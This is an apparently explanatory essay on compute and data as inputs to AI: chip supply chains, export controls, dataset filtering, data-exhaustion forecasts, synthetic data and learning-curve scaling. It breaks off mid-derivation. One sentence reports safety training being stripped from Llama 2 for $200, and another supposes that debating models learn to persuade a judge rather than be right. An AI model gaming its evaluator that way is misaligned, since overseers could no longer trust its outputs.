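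Chip factories use light to print patterns onto silicon, a process called lithography. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print with it, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A shortage of these machines affects AI developers slowly but lasts a long time, because chip manufacturers can't expand without them and there is no other supplier. Some analysts think older machines could also produce advanced chips, but much less efficiently.

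The next stage is fabrication, where TSMC of Taiwan had about 90% of the contract market for the finest chips in 2020 and Samsung had the rest. According to Hwang, one advanced factory can cost up to $20 billion. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022. Their share of factory capacity was higher because they are much larger than phone chips, but TSMC could still in principle have made more of them by making fewer phone chips. A shortage at this stage may therefore appear first as a price increase, as AI companies outbid other customers.

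Shifting factory capacity doesn't help if memory runs out. A processor needs a constant supply of parameters and data, and leading AI chips get it from high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips beside the processor in the same package. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory, and TSMC does much of the packaging. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters fills 200 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the model takes three chips. If memory or packaging falls short, processors sit unfinished and AI chips become more expensive. Developers can respond by storing each parameter in fewer bytes or by training smaller models.

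Finally, the chips need data centres and power. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A site with 100 megawatts could run at most about 78,000 of these chips. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of the data centres outside China that can train large models. A new site can cost billions of dollars and needs permits and an allocation of power. Until these are granted, a developer may own chips that it can't switch on. Power and chip numbers are linked closely enough that Epoch AI could estimate OpenAI's stock of chips from the total power capacity of its data centres.

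These limits matter more in 2026 because budgets are growing fast. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for the year, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If it bought the same kinds of chips at the same prices, it would need three times as much memory and electricity, but memory factories and power lines take longer to expand than a budget does. Developers can get around part of the problem by renting, as Anthropic and Google now do from SpaceX, which rents them some of its data-centre capacity. The leading developers can also grow faster than the total supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Continued scaling would eventually require the whole supply to grow faster. With AI capital spending already approaching $1 trillion a year, Epoch AI believes this would require dramatic economic changes.

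Capital costs and export controls shut smaller economies out of decisions about AI, according to *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026), which bases this conclusion on discussions at a two-day workshop with experts from universities, industry and government. The workshop gathered opinions and did not measure the effect, but the costs at each stage of the supply chain make the conclusion plausible.

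### US export controls and Chinese developers

The US government has tried to use this concentration against China. In 2015 it restricted sales of advanced processors to sites connected with Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer. It also blocked Chinese purchases of semiconductor companies, including the FPGA maker Lattice in 2017. Later controls cover the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

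Sastry and colleagues reported in early 2024 that buyers had responded to export controls by smuggling chips into China, buying weaker chips that the controls did not cover, or renting controlled chips through cloud services.

On one reading, these responses show that the controls work. Smuggling implies that the chips are hard to buy legally, and a developer with weaker chips needs more of them, more electricity and more engineering for the same training run. China would also find it very hard to replace the whole supply chain, since the lithography machines alone took decades to develop. On the opposite reading, chips still get through in the short term, and the controls are self-defeating in the long term because cutting Chinese developers off from foreign chips gives Chinese manufacturers a guaranteed market. If those manufacturers succeed, the United States loses both chip sales and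 leverage.

The controls explain less of China's efforts than the second reading implies. Hwang describes a Chinese plan from 2014, well before the AI boom, to lead the semiconductor industry by 2030, with $100 billion to $150 billion of public and private money. China had only about 6% of the world's most advanced factories in 2015, so it had reason to invest even without the controls. The controls may have added urgency, but the spending alone doesn't show how much.

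The quality of Chinese models doesn't settle the matter either, because a strong model could reflect better methods as easily as smuggled chips. GPT-5 shows that a developer can build a better model with less training compute. And if only about a tenth of research compute goes into final runs, a developer that learns from others which experiments worked needs far fewer chips than the pioneer did. A better test would compare how much training compute Chinese and American developers use over time and what they pay for it, though smuggling and foreign cloud rental make those figures hard to collect.

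### Is compute easier to control than the other inputs?

Export controls rest on the idea that governments can withhold chips more easily than other inputs. Sastry and colleagues make the general case. They rate each input on how easily a government can detect it, keep people from using it and count it, and on how concentrated its supply is:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
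| Easy to detect | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Easy to withhold | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Easy to count | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

The main reason is that compute is physical. A large cluster fills a building and draws as much power as a town. Whoever holds the chips can disconnect a user, and only one person can use a chip at a time. Data and algorithms are files and ideas, which people can copy at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Governments can count researchers but can't easily judge their skill, and civil liberties rightly limit how governments can control them.

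The ratings are the researchers' judgement, and a rating of "high" leaves out some difficulties. A satellite image can show a data centre, but not whether the machines inside are training a model or hosting websites. A government needs reports from the owner to find that out, which raises problems of privacy and trade secrets. Supply may also become less concentrated, perhaps because the controls encourage new suppliers.

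Training compute is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Ranking models by it would put GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, by Epoch AI's estimate. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and the next administration revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Such a threshold misses small specialized models. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained on biological sequences, but AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than that to train. Changing a finished model can also take far less compute than training it. One team removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with a single GPU and $200.

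Sastry and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They also acknowledge that better algorithms and cheaper chips let more people reach any given level of performance each year. They reply that the most advanced models will still need the most compute, so a government could keep track of the few companies that build them. This argument holds only as long as scaling keeps improving models and training stays in large data centres. If developers learn to split a training run efficiently across many small sites, the chips will be much harder to find.

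Another objection is political, because a government that can cut off compute for safety reasons can also cut off its critics or protect established companies from competition. Sastry and colleagues would therefore exempt ordinary computers and small clusters and regulate only the largest clusters. They argue that no university or start-up could afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which they estimate would cost at least $100 million. Under their own assumptions, it would cost about $520 million, since $100 million is the cost of a run the size of GPT-4's. The higher figure strengthens their point for now, but the cost will fall as chips improve, and a fixed threshold would gradually reach smaller companies.

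## Data as an input

Developers measure datasets in tokens because nobody has a better unit. Unlike FLOPs, though, tokens are not interchangeable, because a model learns far more from some than from others. If a developer reports a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, outsiders still don't know how many are duplicates, how accurate and varied the text is, or whether it suits the task.

### What a token count leaves out

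*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) measured duplication in DCLM-Baseline, a large public dataset of filtered web pages. Duplicates and near-duplicates made up 33% of a version built from a small crawl of the web, and 83% of a version built from 20 times as many crawl files. If the number of documents grew in proportion to the number of crawl files, the larger version had only about five times as many distinct documents.

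To measure how duplicates affect training, Fang and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens each. They averaged the results of 22 tests on a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. A sample with the same share of duplicates as the full dataset gave a score of 34.1, and removing duplicates before sampling raised it to 41.7. A plain random sample scored higher still, at 44.4. It contained few duplicates because it was a small part of the whole, but it was more likely to include pages with many copies online, which tend to be better.

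Researchers judge a dataset, like an algorithm, by training a model with it and testing the model, so their judgment depends on the tests they use. In *DataComp-LM*, the paper that introduced the DCLM-Baseline dataset, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) report that their models did well on language tests but lagged behind on code and mathematics, which the researchers had not focused on. They also found that people's ratings of individual pages were of limited use for picking good training text.

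Tokens aren't even the natural unit for every kind of data:

| Kind of data | One example | Usual count | What limits the supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | A photograph and the name of the object in it | Examples | The time of people who label |
| Raw text | A web page | Tokens | What people have written and made accessible |
| Human feedback | Two answers and a person's choice between them | Comparisons | The time of people able to judge |
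| Records from practice environments | A model's attempt to repair a program, with the test results | Attempts or steps | Compute, and environments that score attempts correctly |
| Text written by models | A web page reworded by a model | Tokens | Compute, and how good the writing model is |

ImageNet belongs in the first row. Hwang notes that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled its 14 million pictures. Raw text needs no labels, which is why language models trained on it could grow quickly. Large training sets now mix several kinds of data. Kili Technology's *Data Story* (2026) describes the training text of DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, as deliberately rich in records of models carrying out tasks. A single total for such a mixture combines data with different costs and uses.

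### How filtering works

Li and colleagues started from everything that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had collected before 2023. That came to 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens. They reduced it in four steps:

1. A program extracts the readable text from each page's code. Replacing the archive's own extracted text with the output of a better tool raised the score of a small model from 20.7 to 24.1.
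2. Simple rules discard pages that are not in English, repeat themselves too much, or lack common words such as "the" and "of".
3. Another program removes duplicates, though not all of them, because it works through the collection in separate parts.
4. A small classifier scores every remaining page by how much it resembles a set of good examples, and the researchers keep the top 10%.

The result, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the original. The good examples given to the classifier mostly determine which pages count as high quality. Li and colleagues got the best results from written instructions paired with answers, together with popular posts from a forum where people explain things simply. A model trained on the pages this classifier chose scored 41.0, compared with 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia.

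They then tested whether a smaller, stricter selection beats a larger one. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens each, using the same code and settings, and changed only the share of pages that the classifier let through:

| Share of pages kept | Average of 22 tests | Exam questions correct (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| Top 15% | 39.8 | 27.2% |
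| Top 20% | 38.7 | 24.2% |

The model trained on the most strictly filtered data scored highest on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, although its dataset was half the size of the one from the loosest filter. The model trained on the most loosely filtered data did no better than the 25% expected from guessing. On a broader average of 53 tests, though, the model trained on the top 15% of the data scored about the same as the one trained on the top 10%, and the researchers say they could not sufficiently explore how much scores vary between identical runs.

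This design favours the small dataset, because every model stops after 138 billion tokens, so a larger supply gives little advantage. In a harder test, Fang and colleagues trained a model with 12.6 billion parameters for ten passes over about 25 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline. They compared it with a model that made one pass over ten times as much text from RefinedWeb, the less strictly filtered collection from which the top 10% came. The small dataset again produced the better model, but only with stronger weight decay, which keeps parameters small and discourages memorization. Doubling the weight decay raised the repeated run's score from 48.9 to 52.3. *DataComp* (2023) had already found the same pattern in captioned images, where stricter selections from one pool outperformed larger ones.

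Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that filtering would not help a developer with almost unlimited compute. They took a random 670 million tokens from the same archive, made five filtered versions, and trained models of different sizes on each for many passes. A model with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on nearly all the filtered versions, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the unfiltered text than with any of the five filtered versions. Even adding pages with their words in random order helped larger models, probably because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear together.

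The two results are compatible, because a filter saves compute by throwing away information. This helps while compute is scarce relative to text, but hurts once there is enough compute to train on all the text many times. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full 240 trillion tokens would overtake training on RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ FLOP, 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pre-training runs. They extrapolate this estimate from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, so the exact number is not very reliable. They also expect plainly false text to do harm at any scale, although they found little of it when they checked pages against exam answers. For now developers should filter, but loosely enough to keep variety. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) similarly concludes that filtering helps mainly by removing bad pages, and that a tiny "golden" selection is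 too uniform to train on.

### How much human text is left

In the best-known forecast, *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024. In a 2024 revision with the same title, they moved the date to 2028, with an 80% chance that it falls between 2026 and 2032.

"Will We Run Out of Data?" estimates the supply of text on the web from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Simulating the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Two corrections then largely cancel out. Only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough after duplicates are removed, but a model can usefully read the same text more than once, which the paper treats as multiplying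 the supply by up to five. The final estimate is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

For demand they average two projections. One extends the past growth of training sets, 2.4-fold a year from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other starts from expected compute and assumes 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues found efficient. Substituting N = D/20 into C = 6ND gives

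D = √(20C/6)

so a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 400 trillion tokens. That is roughly the level at which their supply and demand curves meet. Developers often train smaller models on more text than this ratio implies, because small models are cheaper to run. If they use five times as many tokens per parameter, the date moves forward to 2027.

The forecast moved by four years because the definition of usable text changed. In 2022 the researchers counted about 10 trillion tokens, half of them from books, papers and similar sources. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than such sources, and that repeating data does little harm at first. These findings increased the estimated supply at least tenfold.

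Published figures don't support Elon Musk's claim, reported by Fortune (2025), that AI companies had already run out of human data in 2024, if he meant all usable text. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Two years later, DeepSeek used 33 trillion for the larger version of V4, according to Kili Technology, and *MAI-Thinking-1*, a summary of Microsoft's report on that model, gives 30 trillion. The trend in the forecast would have reached about 58 trillion by 2026. If the largest disclosed training sets keep growing at the slower pace from Llama 3 to DeepSeek V4, they will reach 300 trillion around 2032, at the late end of the range. However, several leading companies publish no figures and may be using more data. Musk's claim is also more plausible for the best text, since Li and colleagues' strict filter left only 3.8 trillion tokens of the whole archive.

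Other sources would delay the shortage less than their size suggests. Private messages and closed social media could raise the total to 3,000 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would delay the shortage by only a year and a half, and using them would be a grave breach of privacy. The Decoder reports another Epoch AI estimate that images, video and audio could triple the supply, but with 2.4-fold annual growth in demand, that would add only 15 months. Paying people to write is impractical as a bulk source, because ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Running out would not stop progress at once, since developers can still train larger models on the same text. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI considers the problem surmountable, mainly through text written by models and data other than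 text.

### Compute in place of data

Hwang described in 2018 how developers can use compute to avoid collecting data. A robot arm can learn to grasp objects in a simulated room, where thousands of virtual arms practise at once without wearing out. A game-playing program can generate its own training data by playing against itself. Hwang also described a less direct method, meta-learning, in which a program searches for a better model design. This uses compute and may reduce the number of examples the final model needs, but the model still needs some.

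If compute can substitute for data, companies with many chips can enter industries where they have no historical data. Hwang gives the example of farm machinery, where a simulator could offset the advantage a manufacturer has from years of measurements. He therefore expected automation to advance faster in robotics and competitive markets than in areas where data remain expensive or copyright and privacy law restrict their use.

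AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, is the clearest example of this substitution. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned from records of human Go games. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and random play. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, guided by a neural network, and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. When the game ended, the rules determined the winner. Training then adjusted the network to predict both the search's choices and the result, which made the next search stronger. Each game used compute to produce a new set of labelled positions, and because the system played against itself, its opponent was always equally strong. DeepMind's AlphaZero soon did the same in chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

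This works because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and correctly determine who won each game. Some tasks in mathematics and programming come close, because a program can check the final answer to a problem or run tests on code. Villalobos and colleagues cite AlphaGeometry, which learned to solve geometry problems entirely from generated examples. But code can pass its tests and still be wrong, and a robot trained in a simulator with unrealistic friction may drop things in a real kitchen.

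Much of what people want from a language model cannot be checked automatically. No rule can determine whether a summary is fair, whether legal advice is sound, or whether a history of the First World War gives the right weight to its causes. The results of a business plan can be observed, but only years later, and they depend partly on luck. Developers can ask people to judge the model's answers, which is slow, or use another model as the judge. If they use a model, its mistakes become part of what the trained model is optimized for, and two models debating each other may learn to persuade the judge rather than to be right. Hwang similarly expects simulators to work less well for group behaviour and ecosystems, because nobody understands the underlying forces well enough to program them.

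### Training on text written by models

A model that learns from its own output can deteriorate if nothing checks that output, a process researchers call model collapse. Suppose a fact appears in one out of every 10,000 human documents, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 documents to train the next model. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. In that case, a model trained only on those documents can't learn the fact, and later generations can't recover it. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the same loss of rare events and unusual wording over repeated rounds, and adds that relying on a few synthetic sources instead of many makes the model more fragile.

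Some theoretical results are even more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026), reviewing this work, reports a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes the effect as an error floor that more data cannot remove. This corresponds to a higher E in the power law given earlier.

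Experiments with real language models give more encouraging results. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that rephrased web text, mixed with natural text, brought substantial benefits and no sign of degradation after one round. Model-written textbook-style text often made results worse, even when mixed with plenty of natural text. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) compared two models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on 40 billion tokens in total but limited to 10 billion tokens of human documents. One was trained on the documents four times, and the other was trained on them once, with generated reasoning added to explain them. The first model's progress slowed or stopped, while the second kept improving, especially at mathematics. Part of the gain may come from what the model that generated the reasoning had learned from its own, much larger training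 set.

Industrial results point the same way but are harder to interpret. NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC* presents a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them synthetic. Among 8-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion tokens, the one that used the dataset's best portion scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than the one that used DCLM-Baseline. NVIDIA also changed the filtering, so the 5.6 points don't measure the value of the synthetic text alone.

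Whether generated text helps or harms the model trained on it seems to depend on whether the text carries information from outside the model that wrote it. A rephrased page keeps the facts of its human source, and a solved equation that passes a check has been confirmed by something other than the model. A textbook chapter written from a model's memory adds no outside information. This would explain why rephrasing helps where free composition fails. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) is based on the same idea, and its generators learn to rewrite human text both faithfully and informatively. The number of rounds also matters, as does keeping human text in the mixture. The theory of a permanent floor could still be correct, since a small rise in E would be invisible while the reducible error is large, and nobody has trained a model large enough to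 test it.

Developers also don't fully control how much synthetic text they use. Villalobos and colleagues note that OpenAI's models alone reportedly produced 100 billion words a day by 2024. That is about 45 trillion tokens a year, more than the training set of DeepSeek V4. Some of this text ends up on the web without a label. The archive used in the filtering experiments stops before 2023 and probably contains little of it. Mohri and colleagues expect later crawls to contain more and consider it unclear whether this will do harm.

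## How error falls as the dataset grows

A developer deciding whether to pay for more data needs to know how much it would lower the model's error. Researchers estimate this with learning curves.

### Early evidence from text and images

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) studied words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than", because they wanted to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft. The program is given a sentence with the word blanked out and has to choose the right one. Nobody has to label the examples by hand, because well-edited text already contains the correct word.

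Most researchers at the time compared methods on a million words or less. Banko and Brill collected a billion words, trained four simple learning methods on growing portions of them, and tested the results on articles from the Wall Street Journal. Accuracy rose by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in data and was still rising at a billion words. They suggested that researchers reconsider how they divide time and money between improving algorithms and collecting more text.

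The gains depended on correct labels. In another experiment, Banko and Brill trained ten classifiers on a million words, used them to label more text, and kept only the cases on which all ten agreed. Accuracy in choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% with labels from 100 million additional words, but fell to 95.9% with 500 million. With correct labels for the full billion words, accuracy reached 98.8%.

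Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues at Google found a similar pattern in images. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), they trained an image model on 10 million, 30 million, 100 million and 300 million pictures. A program had labelled the pictures, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. They then trained each version further on two other tasks: locating objects in a picture and marking which pixels belong to each object. Scores on both tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pictures. If this pattern continued, going from 100 million pictures to a billion would help about as much as going from 10 million to 100 million. Mahajan and colleagues reported the same pattern in 2018 with pictures from Instagram, according to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021).

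Sun and colleagues didn't measure a curve for classification accuracy, though later papers often cite this as a finding about it. They report only that pretraining on all 300 million pictures raised accuracy on ImageNet from 77.5% to 79.2%. They believe their results underestimate the value of data. They chose their training settings based on experience with about a million pictures, and four passes through the full collection took two months on 50 GPUs, so they could do little searching for better settings. Larger networks also gained more from the extra pictures.

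Accuracy can't keep rising logarithmically forever, because it can't exceed 100%. A power law in the error avoids this problem, but over a short range the two curves are hard to tell apart. Suppose the dataset grows 30-fold, as in Sun and colleagues' experiment, and error falls from 60% as a power law with an exponent of 0.1. The error ends at 42.7%. Halfway along the logarithmic data axis, the power law gives 50.6%, while a straight line between the endpoints gives 51.4%. With only four noisy measurements, it is hard to tell which curve is right.

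### The Baidu experiments

Hestness and colleagues used a much wider range of dataset sizes, typically 100-fold to 1,000-fold, in four domains: translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. At each doubling of the training set, the researchers looked for the model size that gave the lowest error on the validation set:

1. They chose a leading model design and removed features that discourage memorization, such as weight decay.
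2. They searched for the best version of the model on the smallest and largest training sets, varying the number and width of its layers.
3. For the sets in between, they used the best size at one step to guess a range of sizes for the next, and trained models across that range. They usually varied training settings such as the batch size too.
4. They plotted the lowest error at each dataset size.

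The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time. The search for model sizes matters because a model of fixed size eventually runs out of capacity, and its error curve then flattens even if a larger model could still learn more from the data. The best model size grew more slowly than the dataset; for word prediction, doubling the data required about 1.6 times as many parameters. These experiments treat the best model size as a function of dataset size, while later researchers combined the two in a single formula.

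In every domain, error followed a power law over a wide range. The last two columns of this table follow from the exponents, ignoring any floor:

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent β | Fall in error with 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | Wrong tokens | about 0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
| Predicting the next word | Cross-entropy | 0.066 | 14% | 39,000 times |
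| Predicting the next character | Cross-entropy | 0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
| ImageNet, top guess | Wrong pictures | 0.309 | 51% | 9.4 times |
| ImageNet, top five guesses | Wrong pictures | 0.488 | 67% | 4.1 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 50% | 10 times |

The table exaggerates how much less word prediction gains from more data than image classification does. Halving the cross-entropy from 4 nats to 2 would reduce the perplexity, which is the number of equally likely words the model is in effect choosing among, from 55 to 7. Even the 14% fall in cross-entropy that comes with ten times the data would reduce it from 55 to 31.

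The largest training set for word models was 40% of a collection of about a billion words. Halving the loss from there would take about 39,000 times as much data, or roughly 16 trillion words, which is about the scale of today's largest disclosed training sets. This estimate is far outside the range of the experiment, which covered a 400-fold increase in data. Part of the loss on text is irreducible, so 16 trillion words might not be enough.

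The translation exponent is the least certain. Hestness and colleagues obtained 0.128 by projecting the curve forward. When they kept the model size fixed and allowed for an error floor, they got 0.30 and 0.36. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) cites later translation experiments with exponents from 0.35 to 0.48, depending on the language pair.

### Three regions of the learning curve

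Hestness and colleagues divide a typical learning curve into three regions. In the small-data region, the model does little better than guessing, as image classifiers did with fewer than about 25 pictures per class. In the power-law region, each increase in data lowers the error by a predictable ratio. In the irreducible-error region, the curve flattens because neither more data nor a larger model can lower the error further.

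The experiments never reached the irreducible-error region on a real task, and the region appeared only in toy problems. Some curves still flattened because the smaller models ran out of capacity. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million parameters stopped at around 860 hours. A model with 87 million parameters stayed close to the power law on larger datasets.

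Poor training settings can have the same effect. The word models' error began to exceed the power law's prediction at about 10% of the full text collection. Larger batches and bigger parameter updates usually closed much of the gap. A developer whose curve flattens should therefore try a larger model and new settings before concluding that more data won't help. Comparing the model with people is another check, since a model that does worse than a person with the same information probably has room to improve.

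### Better models and the slope of the curve

In Hestness and colleagues' experiments, a better model design lowered the whole learning curve but barely changed its slope. Two quite different kinds of recurrent network (a design that processes text in sequence) had exponents of 0.066 and 0.070 for word prediction. Two differently built speech recognisers had exponents of 0.299 and 0.296. For character models, changing the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) cut the error by about 5% but left the exponent almost the same.

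You can convert such a shift into an amount of data. If error = k / D^β and a new method lowers k, the old method would need

(old k / new k)^(1/β)

times as much data to reach the same error. The 5% improvement in the character models is worth about 1.7 times the data. With the image exponent of 0.309, a 5% improvement would be worth only about 1.2 times the data. Better methods therefore save the most data where the curve is flattest. As long as the exponent stays the same, the saving is also the same at every dataset size, so developers could compare designs cheaply on small datasets and expect the winner to keep its lead. A steeper curve would save more with every increase in data.

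Hestness and colleagues tested only a few designs, and all their text and speech models used recurrent layers, which Transformers have since largely replaced in language models. Kaplan and colleagues' Transformers had an exponent of about 0.095 for dataset size. But the two studies used different text and tokens, so the higher exponent doesn't show that the Transformer design made the curve steeper.

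Meir, Sardi and colleagues (2022), in *Power-law Scaling to Assist with Key Challenges in Artificial Intelligence*, found a case where a network's depth affected how fast error fell as the dataset grew. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, showing each example only once. Error fell as a power of the dataset size, with an exponent of about 0.30 for one hidden layer, 0.34 for two and 0.385 for three. With little data, the single-layer network had the lowest error. They estimated that two layers become more accurate than one at about 480 examples per digit, and three more accurate than two at about 4,100. Both figures are extrapolations, because the fits used at most 240 examples per digit.

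When Meir and colleagues trained on the same examples many times, networks with one, two or three layors had very similar errors. This suggests that the deeper networks just needed more training to use what was in the data. Adding combinations of two pixels as inputs still helped after many passes, raising the exponent from about 0.4 to about 0.5.

These results conflict with a strict rule that design never changes the exponent. Their relevance to language models is unclear. Large language models often see most of their text only once, as Meir and colleagues' networks did in the first experiment, but a network with 100 units per layer is a poor proxy for one with billions of parameters. Evidence that some algorithms save a larger share of compute in larger runs also counts against the rule.

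### Choosing examples to beat the power law

Developers may also be able to change the slope by choosing better examples. Sorscher and colleagues point out that reducing error from 3% to 2% can take ten times as much data, which suggests that most of the added examples are redundant. If developers could remove those examples, which is called data pruning, error might fall much faster as the number of training examples grows.

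The theory starts with a perceptron, a very simple network that separates two classes with a flat boundary. A teacher perceptron labels random points, and a student perceptron learns from them. Points are harder to classify the closer they are to the teacher's boundary. Without pruning, the student's error falls as a power law in the size of the dataset, with an exponent of 1.

The best choice of training examples depends on how many there are. When data are scarce, the student should train on easy points, because it first needs to find the rough position of the boundary. When data are plentiful, hard points are better because they show exactly where the boundary lies. Sorscher and colleagues found the same pattern in an image classifier.

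If the developer always keeps the same share of the data, such as the hardest half, the error falls quickly at first but then returns to a power law with the original exponent of 1. To do better, the developer has to keep a smaller share as the collection grows. The error can then fall at least exponentially, so each additional thousand examples, for instance, cuts it by at least the same percentage. Random examples become less informative as the student improves, while examples chosen this way keep adding about the same amount of information.

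This assumes that the developer can tell which points are hard. In practice, the developer has to rank them with a partly trained model, whose boundary will be somewhat wrong. If the boundary is 10 degrees off, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. Once the developer reaches that limit, error again follows a power law.

Sorscher and colleagues then tested pruning on three image datasets, including ImageNet. As the datasets grew and pruning became stricter, error fell faster than a power law over the range they tested. The gains on ImageNet were modest. Most ranking methods worked poorly, and the best ones let them discard about 20% of the pictures without losing accuracy. One of these, which needs no labels, groups similar pictures and treats those far from the centre of any group as hard. The researchers note that ImageNet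 may be difficult to prune because its makers had already removed many uninformative pictures.

*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) is more pessimistic, arguing that methods which score each example generally fail when they keep 30% of the data or less, and so can't beat the power law. This fits Sorscher and colleagues' theory, in which exponential improvement requires keeping an ever smaller share of the data, and an imperfect ranking of examples stops helping once that share is small enough. The disagreement is mainly over whether anyone can build a good enough ranking.

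Even a perfect ranking would save less than the phrase "beating power law scaling" suggests, because Sorscher and colleagues plot error against the number of examples kept, which leaves out the work of collecting the larger pool. Pruning saves training compute, and it can also save labelling work if the ranking needs no labels. Banko and Brill had already shown the saving in labelling in 2001, when they chose sentences to label partly by how much a group of classifiers disagreed about them. For the same number of labels, a larger pool of candidate sentences gave higher accuracy. But they had to choose half of the sentences at random, because a sample of only the most uncertain cases was too one-sided.

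Filters for web text usually keep a fixed share of pages, such as the best 10%. If the perceptron theory carries over to language, which nobody has established, such filters reduce error but don't make it fall faster in the long run as the dataset grows.

### Why classical theory predicted steeper curves

Before these experiments, theorists mostly expected an exponent of 0.5 or 1. Both numbers come from simple learning problems.

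For 0.5, consider a model that estimates how often a fair coin lands heads by counting. Hestness and colleagues prove that its average error after n tosses is about

1 / √(2πn)

When we estimate a fair coin's probability of heads from the share of tosses that land heads, the average error is about 0.04 after 100 tosses and 0.004 after 10,000. The error falls tenfold when the data grow 100-fold, because random deviations partly cancel out.

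The exponent is 1 when examples can rule out wrong answers with certainty. Suppose a machine always fails above some temperature, and a model has to find that temperature from n past cases. It must lie between the hottest run that succeeded and the coolest that failed, so only those two cases matter. The gap between them shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so ten times as many cases make the estimate ten times as precise.

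In both problems the model has one unknown number to learn, and every data point helps to estimate it. Many classical results similarly assume either that some available model fits the data correctly or that there are far more data points than things for the model to learn. Language is different because a larger collection of text contains new names, facts and turns of phrase, so there is always more to learn. This may be why the exponents for real tasks are so much smaller.

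### The dimension of the data

One theory explains small exponents by the dimension of the data, which is the number of independent ways in which examples differ, such as the position, size and lighting of an object in a photograph. Sorscher and colleagues cite Sharma and Kaplan, among others, for this view.

In the simplest version, a model predicts well for a new example if it has seen a similar one in training. Halving the distance to the nearest training example takes twice as many examples along a line, four times as many in a square, eight times as many in a cube and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. If error is proportional to this distance, then β = 1/d.

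An exponent of 0.309 would correspond to about 3 dimensions and one of 0.066 to about 15. These dimensions shouldn't be taken literally, because a model that can fit smooth curves between its training examples will have a larger exponent for the same dimension. Even so, the relevant dimension can't be the number of inputs. Each picture in Hestness and colleagues' experiments had 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, and if all of these varied independently, more data would hardly help.

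### Skills learned in order of frequency

Another theory treats a model's ability as a collection of separate skills or facts, some common and some rare. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) trace this theory to work by Michaud and colleagues in 2023.

Suppose the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to 1/k^(1+a), and a model learns a skill once it has seen some minimum number of examples of it. With D training examples, the model has learned the most common skills, down to some rank K. Skill K appears about D/K^(1+a) times in the data, and this must equal the minimum, so K grows in proportion to D^(1/(1+a)). The remaining error comes from the rarer skills, whose total frequency is proportional to 1/K^a. Putting the two together gives

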